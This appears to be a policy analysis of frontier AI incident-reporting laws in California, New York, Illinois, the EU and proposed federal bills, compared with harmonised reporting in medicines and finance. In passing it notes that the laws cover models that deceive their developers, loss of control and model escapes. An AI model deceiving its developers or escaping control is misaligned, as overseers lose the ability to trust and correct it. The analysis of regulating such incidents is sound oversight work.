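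On balance, the evidence supports protecting some of the reports that companies make to regulators, but not withholding the records those reports are based on. A developer needs those records for its own safety work, and an injured person may need them to prove a claim.

### Safe harbours and narrower protections

The Code's statement that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing gives little protection in an American court. A plaintiff can generally use a company's own statements against it, whether or not the company meant to admit fault. Federal and California rules stop plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an incident to prove negligence, but courts often let them use the analysis that led to those improvements.

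Herbosch and Bastians suggest a safe harbour like the one in aviation, which protects people from sanctions if they report an incident. In the United States, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system can avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. In a softer version for AI, the AI Office would announce that it treats developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and would rather monitor than punish them. Either version would give companies a reason to report doubtful cases such as RubyGems, but the Oakland hospital and California's Attorney General could still sue.

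A second aviation rule, from American law, bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in claims for damages, but they can still obtain the wreckage data and question witnesses. A similar rule for AI would keep a developer's incident report from the jury but leave the engineer's memo and the test logs available. Schwarcz and his co-authors propose a similar exchange for data breaches, in which companies would get confidentiality whether or not they involved a lawyer and would have to disclose specified evidence in return.

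Legislation could also solve the problem in *Pacific Pictures*. Congress has done this for banks, which can give privileged documents to federal, state and foreign bank supervisors without waiving the privilege against anyone else. A similar law for AI could cover documents given to the AI Office and the state offices. Plaintiffs would lose little, because without such a law a well-advised company would try not to share the documents at all. A state could pass its own version, but federal courts would not have to follow it in cases under federal law.

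The need for such a rule may grow in California. The organisation that published Herbosch's article has also recommended that Cal OES be allowed to compel records and testimony, and that developers be required to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. If the legislature granted Cal OES that power, it could demand the engineer's memo as the AI Office can, and the company would have to decide when to object to demands from both regulators.

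## Will any regulator accept compliance with another's rules?

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois each have an equivalence clause, which lets a developer meet a state duty by following another government's standard instead, but only federal standards qualify. The EU has no such clause, although its AI Office can consider American filings as evidence. How much duplicated work disappears therefore depends largely on Congress, where members had put forward three frontier AI bills by early December 2026.

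### How a federal standard can replace a state duty

California's clause, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lets Cal OES adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal document must set incident-reporting requirements that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. Once a developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to use the federal standard, it complies with California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones. If it violates the federal standard, it also violates California law.

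The developer can later withdraw its declaration. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

Suppose Congress requires developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department within ten days, and Cal OES designates that law. The imagined company files its declaration, choosing the federal standard. It discovers an incident on 1 June 2027 and sends the federal report on 13 June, two days late. Because of its declaration, the company has now broken both laws, and California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Without the declaration, it would have had until 16 June to send California a separate report.

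The clause saves the company one filing but lets two governments punish the same mistake. California's form has only four short items, so a cautious company might prefer to keep filing it.

The same law, with its ten-day deadline, would probably not qualify in New York, where the deadline is 72 hours. A federal law would have to come close to the shortest state deadline to replace the reports in all three states. It might also need an emergency rule, because California's 24-hour notice of imminent danger is in the section that the federal standard would replace.

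California and New York do not require the federal law to provide for sending them a copy of each report. The New York State Senate's wording on this point is almost the same as California's. If many developers chose a federal standard, the state offices could fail to learn of incidents unless a federal agency passed the reports on.

Morrison Foerster explains that the California and New York clauses cover only incident reports, while the Illinois clause also covers the safety framework and the independent audit. A federal audit could therefore replace the yearly audit that only Illinois requires. The auditors promised under the White House Accord would not be enough by themselves, because the Accord is voluntary. But if a federal agency issued audit standards as guidance, Illinois could consider designating them. The standards would then become enforceable against any developer that had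 chosen to rely on them.

### Why an EU or New York report does not count in California

California's clause mentions only federal documents. If the imagined company sends the AI Office a full account of an incident, it must still file the short form with Cal OES. A report to New York doesn't count either. California would lose little by accepting a copy of the nearly identical New York report, but its legislature would first have to change the clause.

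Complying with EU rules could count indirectly in California if a federal agency adopted those rules as its own guidance and Cal OES then designated that guidance. But the Code of Practice would be a poor fit because the states also require reports of deceptive models that have harmed nobody.

In September 2026, Morrison Foerster still described designation as a future step. By early December, the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, and Congress had passed no law on frontier AI incidents that a state could designate. The clauses had therefore probably not yet relieved any developer of a duty.

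### What the EU accepts as proof

Article 55 of the AI Act lets a provider rely on the Code of Practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. A provider that follows neither the code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are good enough.

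None of these options lets a company satisfy the AI Office by showing that it has complied with SB 53. The Act allows foreign bodies to assess high-risk AI systems under international agreements, but that provision doesn't cover general-purpose models.

A company can still submit American documents as evidence. Meta could use its Californian framework to show how it tests for biological risk, though probably not how it handles manipulation. An Illinois audit could show that a company had kept its promises, but not that the promises were strict enough for the EU. Test results from a government laboratory would probably be stronger evidence than either, because they wouldn't depend on the company's own account.

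The AI Office may also come under pressure to rely less on what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society and two other groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself. A Californian framework is also a company's own declaration, so it would not give the AI Office an independent check on the company's claims.

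A developer also gets less certainty from submitting evidence than from an equivalence clause. A developer that follows a designated federal standard has complied with the state duty, even if Cal OES would have preferred a fuller report, whereas the AI Office can read an American report and still ask for more.

A shared technical standard could let some of the same work count under both EU and Illinois law. Suppose the European standards bodies and a US federal agency adopted the same international standard for testing frontier models. A developer that followed it could benefit from the EU's presumption of conformity and, if Illinois designated the federal version, satisfy part of the state's framework duty, though it would still have to file in both places.

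### The attempt to override state laws

President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the White House science office to recommend legislation overriding those that conflict with the administration's policy, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the order also relies on cuts to states' federal broadband funding.

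Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warned that SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act could conflict with these efforts. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a developer that missed a California deadline could not use the order as a defence.

Congress does have that power. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan had already faced strong opposition to the bar, which would have lasted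 three years.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says this wording could override all three state frontier laws. Because the bar on state law was explicit, a developer would not have had to prove that obeying both state and federal law was impossible or that the state law obstructed a federal purpose. The developer might still have had to argue that "development" covered the state duties that concern models already on sale.

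In exchange, large developers would have had federal duties to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, whereas most of the state definition does. But the draft left out models that deceive their developers. Replacing the state laws with the draft would have added reports of harmless escapes but dropped reports of deception.

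The two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July. It restored deception to the definition, which still covered theft of model weights and loss of control without requiring an injury. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack as a loss of control.

The July text also set different size limits from the states, defining a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The start-up with $80 million in revenue, which the states exempt from most duties, could therefore have needed a federal framework and a yearly audit if it had spent that much.

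Illinois would have had to judge whether that federal framework was equivalent to its own. The nine topics in the July bill covered how a developer decides whether to use a model internally. Unlike the state laws, the bill had no separate topic on managing the risks of that use, so an official could reasonably have decided either way.

One provision of the bill would have let state attorneys general opt in to receive certain federal reports, so a developer might have filed once with the federal government while several states received copies. In their announcement on Capitol Releases, the sponsors presented the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

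None of this became law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Three bills that leave stronger state laws in place

By December, the leading proposals had moved away from overriding the states. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares three of them: the SAFE AI Act, a revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

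| | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Representative Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Schiff (Democrat) |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Binding federal safety standards | Evaluations, with no binding safety standards | Government approval before release |

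Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants to leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

A federal floor would initially mean more work for the imagined company, because the number of statutes that bind it would rise from five in January 2027 to six. The federal duties would replace state ones only where a state agency designated them under an equivalence clause. If the federal law did not override state laws, those clauses would become the main way for it to reduce the company's filings.

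The company might also have to work out which state laws count as "stronger". New York requires four short items within 72 hours. If a federal law required a full investigation report within ten days, New York's rule would have the stricter deadline but require less content. The safest course would be to comply with both, as the company already does with California's and New York's rules.

Any relief would take time. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would not apply until July 2028, six months after Illinois's framework and audit duties begin. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by early January, when the current Congress ends. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump could veto a law that left state rules in place.

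### Who wants one national rule?

OpenAI wants a national law and, until there is one, state laws that closely match each other. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, calls this "reverse federalism", in which states adopt the same core rules and Congress later builds a national standard on them. His core rules cover a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warns that a patchwork of state laws would be hard for regulators to enforce and would divert developers' money from safety, especially at start-ups.

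The point about start-ups is weak for these laws, because the heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Lehane argues more convincingly that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, because federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems. That is a reason for federal testing of models, but not for a state to give up a four-item incident report.

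OpenAI's position also shifted over the summer. In July, Lehane warned against "policy creep" in the states. In September, his *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) endorsed four more California bills, including one that would set rules for AI auditors, and said that harmonisation should not freeze requirements in place. He cited the recent jump in AI capabilities as the reason for supporting bills the company had not backed before.

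On 16 October, Politico published Anthropic's own draft of a federal bill, which the company had circulated to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. He also fears that passing a weak law would prevent a stronger one. This is a critic's account of a leaked draft, but the concern applies to any national rule. A single standard is easier to follow than several, though a mistake in it affects the whole country.

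The governors who signed the first two state laws also favoured a common approach. Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul said New York's law builds on California's to create a "unified benchmark". But neither law accepts a report filed in the other state.

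Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls the New York law "another unique state standard", citing its 72-hour deadline. The label is accurate, but the current state laws don't impose contradictory duties. Their differences add some cost, which makes only a modest case for federal override. That case would be stronger if more states passed laws with their own definitions.

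Safety groups want a national law that leaves state laws in place. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards. They also want the government, not the companies, to set binding safety rules.

Americans for Responsible Innovation had earlier objected to simply copying California's law. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that SB 53 is hard to update and that federal agencies should be able to set standards formally. It preferred New York's bill, which then prohibited releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York later replaced that text. The objection matters for reverse federalism because rules that three legislatures could agree on quickly may be too limited for a national law meant to last.

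### A common form is not a common duty

Governments can agree on what an incident report should look like without agreeing on when a company must send one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed a common form with 29 criteria for describing an incident in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. Countries can use the same approach to reporting and still decide how to respond under their own laws.

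If the AI Office and Cal OES had both adopted that form before July 2026, OpenAI could have described the Hugging Face hack once for both. But California's definition would still not have covered the hack, so OpenAI would not have been required to send the form to Cal OES.

The three states do the opposite, sharing a definition but requiring separate filings. To remove the extra filings, the states would have to accept each other's reports, as regulators in some other industries do with inspections.

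A common form would be much easier to introduce than a common duty. California's statute requires the Cal OES form to include four items but does not prohibit others, so the office could probably accept a longer international form that contained all four. A common duty would require legislatures to agree on which events count, how quickly companies must report them and what happens if they don't. Under California's equivalence clause, Cal OES could not designate a federal document that merely copied the OECD's criteria, because the document must also set reporting requirements at least roughly as strict as the state's.

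Talks on a wider agreement had not reached that level of detail by late 2026. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the American midterm elections. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and argues that incidents like the Hugging Face hack often cross borders. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees a chance to work with Congress but expects it to take time. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the groups behind the open letter want the EU to support.

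OpenAI also wants compatible international standards, but under American leadership. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed a forum that would set accepted standards, analyse risks and give countries and companies that follow the rules access to the technology. The EU would have to decide whether the forum's standards could satisfy its own law. It could adopt them as harmonised standards without changing the AI Act, but accepting an American regulator's decision in place of the AI Office's would probably require new legislation.

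## What do medicines and finance show about one dossier for many regulators?

Drug companies send regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan largely the same dossier for a new medicine. Financial regulators have agreed on a common format for reporting computer failures and other incidents. Neither industry has a worldwide regulator, and regulators that share documents still make separate decisions. Their experience suggests that frontier developers could write most of their material once, but that regulators need years of preparation before they rely on each other's checks.

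### The common dossier for medicines

Before the 1990s, companies had to repeat many slow and expensive tests in all three regions, according to a 2000 account by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1990, regulators and industry associations from the three regions founded the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). BfArM, Germany's medicines regulator, says experts from regulators and industry work together there to remove differences in technical requirements.

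The ICH agreed on much of the testing first and turned to the paperwork later. By 2000 each region still wanted the results arranged in its own way. Japan required a summary called the *gaiyo*, for example, while Europe required expert reports. The solution was the Common Technical Document, which EMA's *ICH guideline M4 (R4) on common technical document (CTD)* (2021) divides into five modules (EMA is the European Medicines Agency):

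- Module 1 holds regional material, such as application forms and the proposed label.
- Module 2 summarises the scientific evidence.
- Module 3 covers the drug's quality and manufacture.
- Module 4 contains laboratory and animal studies.
- Module 5 contains studies in people.

Only Module 1 of the Common Technical Document, the shared format for medicine applications, is designed to differ between regulators. The ICH approved the format on 8 November 2000, and the European Commission (2003) wrote it into EU law by directive. From July 2003 it was mandatory for new medicines in the EU and Japan and "strongly recommended" in the United States, according to EUPATI's *Format of the Submission*, a training page for patients. The FDA made the electronic version compulsory for new drug applications in 2017. RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations* lists China, Canada, South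 Korea and Saudi Arabia among the other countries that accepted it by early 2025.

The format specifies where a company puts each study but not which studies it must do, so regulators can still ask for different evidence, or more detail about the same evidence. ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, reports that companies still prepare region-specific dossiers on manufacturing and quality, even though the product is the same everywhere, and have to maintain the differences for as long as they sell it.

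### Side effects: the same deadlines, separate reports

The ICH went further on side effects by agreeing on when a company must report as well as what the report contains. FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995) reproduces the ICH guideline, E2A, for drugs still in clinical trials. A company must report a reaction quickly if it is serious, unexpected and reasonably likely to be linked to the drug. If such a reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the company has seven days to notify regulators and eight more to send a fuller report. It has 15 days to report other such reactions.

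The first report needs only an identifiable patient, a suspect drug, a source, and a qualifying event. A companion standard, E2B, defines the electronic fields, so a company's software can send the same case to several authorities. The company still has to send it to each authority that requires a report.

E2A did not change national law by itself. In a footnote to its copy, the FDA told companies to follow the existing American rules, which had different deadlines and definitions, until it revised them. The United States, the EU and Japan now all have the seven-day rule, but according to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, they still differ on what counts as "unexpected". In Europe and the United States, a reaction stays unexpected until the company adds it to the handbook it gives to trial doctors, while in Japan it becomes expected as soon as the company has alerted those doctors.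 A second case of the same reaction that is serious but not life-threatening may therefore need a rapid report in Europe but not in Japan.

### How Europe and America came to trust each other's inspectors

The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but never fully implemented that part of the deal. They amended the deal in 2017, and recognition began that November. Abdoo (2019), in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*, describes how the FDA prepared. From 2014, American experts watched EU officials audit the inspectorates of all 28 member states. The FDA also needed a confidentiality commitment from each one and evidence that it controlled conflicts of interest.

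The audits used 78 indicators, according to FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023). The FDA then made its own assessment, reading sample inspection reports, training records and national laws. An inspectorate could use different procedures from the FDA's, but it needed the skills and legal powers to do an equivalent job. The FDA finished this work for human medicines in July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement. It completed the assessments for veterinary medicines only on 29 May 2026, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026).

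The EU and the US share inspection findings but decide penalties separately. If Irish inspectors find contamination at a factory near Cork, the FDA can rely on their report and choose its own response. Both sides keep the right to inspect anywhere. The arrangement still excludes human vaccines and drugs in clinical trials.

Some evidence suggests that recognition saves work. Abdoo reports that by December 2019 the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading its partners' reports. *MRA*, a trade news item, cites the FDA's figure of 25 per cent fewer routine surveillance inspections in the EU that year. Importers also no longer have to retest each batch of American-made medicine in Europe if the manufacturer has tested it in the United States.

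The saving has limits. *Despite MRA*, another trade article, reports that the two sides paused work on pre-approval inspections. It also reports that inspections covered by the FDA's recognition agreements rose from 144 in 2022 to 187 in 2023, while the FDA's own inspections worldwide rose from 548 to 776. An American expert committee found surprisingly little data on how well such agreements work, so their effect on patient safety is harder to judge than the number of inspections avoided.

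### Do regulators who read the same dossier reach the same decision?

The FDA and EMA usually reach the same decision about a medicine. A joint study by the two agencies compared their decisions on 107 applications for new medicines from 2014 to 2016 and found agreement in more than 90 per cent. *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA at first declined eight drugs that EMA had approved, then approved all eight later. After resubmissions and appeals, the agencies still disagreed about two drugs. In a later comparison of generic drugs, the FDA found 95 per cent agreement for 2017 to 2020.

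Neither study compared decisions before and after the common dossier was introduced, so these figures do not show that it caused the agreement. EMA attributes the agreement to closer cooperation since 2003, including joint working groups on subjects such as cancer and rare diseases. Some early disagreements arose because EMA often received an application later than the FDA, with more mature results.

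The two agencies agree less often when the evidence is thin or the question calls for more judgement. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, describes a study of requests for special support for promising drugs. The agencies reached different conclusions on 58 (38.4 per cent) of the requests they both received, most often because they interpreted the same data differently or ran their programmes differently.

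Cancer drugs show a similar pattern. Kim, Urushihara and colleagues (2026), in *FDA first to global follow-on*, examined 36 drugs that the FDA had approved first, through its fast route for drugs with early evidence. The EMA later approved 28, 20 of them by its fast route. Japan approved 15, but only one by its fast route. The regulators generally agreed on how to measure benefit, but the EMA often considered a broader group of patients or used later data.

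Even when the FDA and EMA usually agree, their patients may not have the same medicines. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) counted 347 new drugs approved by both agencies between 2013 and 2023, 185 approved only by the FDA and 42 only by EMA. The study did not count refusals, so many of these gaps may exist because a company chose not to apply.

ICH expected a common format to save significant time in preparing applications. That is plausible, but the approval figures do not isolate this effect. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* reports that medicines reach many countries late mainly because companies apply there late. In 2022, the lag behind the first application was 66 days for the EMA and 270 days for Switzerland. A shared dossier makes it easier to apply everywhere at once, but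 a company may still start with its largest market.

### Finance: a common form, a common rule and recognition of foreign rules

#### FIRE

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, published a common incident format in April 2025. FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) defines 87 items of information, 39 of them optional. BIS's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026), a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, groups the items into four parts: who is reporting, what happened, how much harm it did, and what caused it. The format has initial, intermediate and final phases and a data model that computers can read.

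FIRE leaves out reporting triggers and deadlines, and each authority decides whether to adopt it. A bank can still use it as an internal master record and translate it into each authority's form. The FSB plans a workshop in 2027 to review how well FIRE works, so it is too early to know how much time it saves.

#### DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets both a common rule and a common form for reporting technology incidents. A bank must notify its regulator within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

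The criteria for a major incident include numerical thresholds, such as losses above €100,000, which give a bank more guidance than the AI Act's "serious harm to property" gives a developer. The bank files with one national authority, which passes the information to the European bodies that need it. This works because one legislature could impose the same duties on banks and authorities.

#### Supervisory colleges

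A supervisory college, usually led by the home country's supervisor, brings together the authorities that oversee different parts of an international bank. Most colleges exchange information and coordinate their work, but those within the EU can also jointly decide how much capital a banking group and its subsidiaries need. If the supervisors cannot agree, the home supervisor decides for the group and each host supervisor decides for its local subsidiary. The European Banking Authority can mediate.

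Regulators in a college can share judgement without giving up their powers. A similar group for frontier AI could have met after the Hugging Face hack, heard one account from OpenAI, and agreed which office would ask which questions.

#### Substituted compliance

American regulators let some foreign firms that trade derivatives follow their home country's rules instead of certain American ones. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) call this substituted compliance. In December 2013, the CFTC found parts of the rules in the EU, Japan and four other jurisdictions comparable to its own. The SEC also requires an agreement with the foreign regulator on supervision and enforcement.

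This resembles the equivalence clauses in the state AI laws, except that it accepts foreign rules. Regulators compare one set of requirements at a time. Under this approach, California might accept an EU report about a death caused by loss of control of a model, but still require its own report when a model deceives its developer and harms nobody.

| Scheme | What regulators share | What each still does itself |
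|---|---|---|
| Common Technical Document | A form | Decides what evidence it needs and whether to approve the drug |
| ICH safety reporting | A rule and an electronic form | Receives and assesses its own report |
| EU–US factory inspections | An inspection's findings | Chooses penalties and can inspect again |
| FIRE | A form | Sets triggers and deadlines |
| DORA | A rule, a form and the reports | Supervises the firms within its remit |
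| Supervisory colleges | Information and sometimes a judgement | Acts alone if members cannot agree |
| Substituted compliance | Acceptance of another country's rule | Can still enforce its own law |

### Which of the conditions does frontier AI meet?

Four conditions helped these schemes work, though a common form needs fewer of them than recognition of inspections does.

| Condition | Example from medicines or finance | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
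|---|---|---|
| Agreed definitions | E2A's meaning of "serious" and "unexpected" | Partly met: three states agree with each other, but not with the EU |
| A standing technical body | ICH | Not met: no body has this role for frontier AI filings |
| Confidentiality agreements | Written commitments from European inspectorates | Mostly unmet: the AI Act allows them, but no known agreement covers the state offices |
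| Trust in the other's inspections | Audits of 28 national inspectorates | Not met: the regulators have too little experience to assess |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus on the definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. Three American states have since adopted the same definition. But Japan's experience with E2A shows that practices can still differ after the main terms are agreed.

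The lack of a technical body may be the easiest gap to close. Government AI institutes from several countries have cooperated on testing since 2024 and could develop common headings and data fields for the regulators to adopt. A group of companies alone would be less suitable because it could favour its members' existing practices. ICH, which gave industry a large role, faced the same concern and barred industry members from chairing its working groups, in changes that *Transnational pharmacogovernance* dates to 2010–12.

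Regulators may need legislation to share confidential information with each other. In 2012, Congress passed a law that let the FDA share certain trade secrets from inspections with foreign governments without the company's consent. The FDA must first certify that the other government can protect the secrets, then obtain a written promise that it will. A state office that wanted to exchange unredacted model reports with Brussels would probably need similar powers.

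Trust between regulators will take longest to build. The EU, for example, cannot yet judge whether an Illinois audit is reliable, because nobody has completed one. Once regulators trust each other, they can benefit in ways they did not expect. When the pandemic stopped most FDA inspections in March 2020, the agency used reports from trusted foreign regulators as one substitute, according to the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress.

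### A shared core for frontier AI

Regulators could start with a common form, which does not require them to trust each other's inspections. A developer would keep one core file with separate sections on its safety policies, the model, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and any incidents. Regional annexes would hold information that only one authority needs.

| Filing | Place in the shared core | Regional annex |
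|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Risks, thresholds and safeguards that all the laws cover | Manipulation and capability forecasts for the EU |
| Model report | Model description, test methods, results and uncertainties | Sample outputs and the full case for release for the EU |
| Incident report | Timeline, harm, model involved and response | Why the event meets each legal definition |
| Internal-use summary | One text for all three states | Any difference in the reporting schedule |
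| Illinois audit | Evidence for the auditor, such as test records | The auditor's own findings |
| Disclosure statement | Company name and address | Ownership details and fees |

The safety framework, model report and incident report would fit this design best. Disclosure statements would gain little, because ownership and fees are unrelated to a model's safety. Answers to a regulator's specific questions would also stay separate, though the company could draw on the core to write them.

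Drug companies send the Common Technical Document to regulators, while the states require AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and model reports. The core of an AI dossier would therefore need a public version as well as a confidential one.

The incident section could borrow from FIRE by letting the company fill in the essential items first and add the cause and lessons later, as the EU's Code of Practice already allows. Voluntary reports of near misses might need a separate channel. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability well, because people who fear a fine are less willing to volunteer information. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight separate voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

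### Is AI too different from medicines?

The most serious difference is that AI lacks settled test methods. When ICH designed its common dossier, it had already agreed on many technical requirements, and much of the saving came from not repeating tests. Two laboratories testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may use different questions, tools and time limits and reach different answers, and reporting both results under the same heading would not make them comparable.

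This weakens the case for recognising each other's test results more than the case for a common form. The Common Technical Document does not specify which studies a company must run, and an AI version could likewise require a developer to describe its method without requiring a particular one. Comparable descriptions might help regulators learn which methods work. But until regulators agree on methods, the form would mainly save developers some writing, and a regulator could still ask for the tests to be rerun.

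Models also change faster than drugs. A developer may update a model several times between launches, while a pill's active substance stays the same from year to year. The drug format partly solves this problem, because companies divide the dossier into separate files and replace only those whose contents have changed. Suppose the imagined company improves its model's coding skills in July 2027, checks all its earlier results, and finds that only those on cyberattacks have changed. It could replace that part of the core and keep the rest. For a new model with very different abilities, it would have to rewrite most of the dossier.

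A common standard can also become hard to change. The version of the dossier's quality guideline listed in EMA's *ICH* (2003) dates from July 2003, and a draft replacement, ICH's *The Common Technical Document for the Registration of Pharmaceuticals for Human Use* (2025), went out for consultation only in May 2025. A delay of nearly 22 years would do far more harm to a rule about which AI capabilities are dangerous than to a rule about where to describe them. Regulators could therefore harmonise the headings, with a fixed date for reviewing them, as the FSB has for FIRE, and leave each government free to raise its safety requirements.

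Regulators that received the same file from a developer could still reach different decisions. The FDA approved Endari, a treatment for sickle cell disease, after a trial in which patients who took it had fewer hospital visits for painful crises than those on a placebo. The EMA's experts considered the main study and were not persuaded that the drug worked. Such disagreements frustrate companies, but they also give patients some protection if one regulator makes a mistake.

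Such disagreements should usually cause fewer problems for AI developers, because the current state laws and the AI Act do not generally require a regulator's approval before launch. The imagined company could send the same account of its cyberattack tests to the AI Office and New York's new office, and one might have no questions while the other wants stronger safeguards. The company would still have to respond to both, but it would only have to write the account once.
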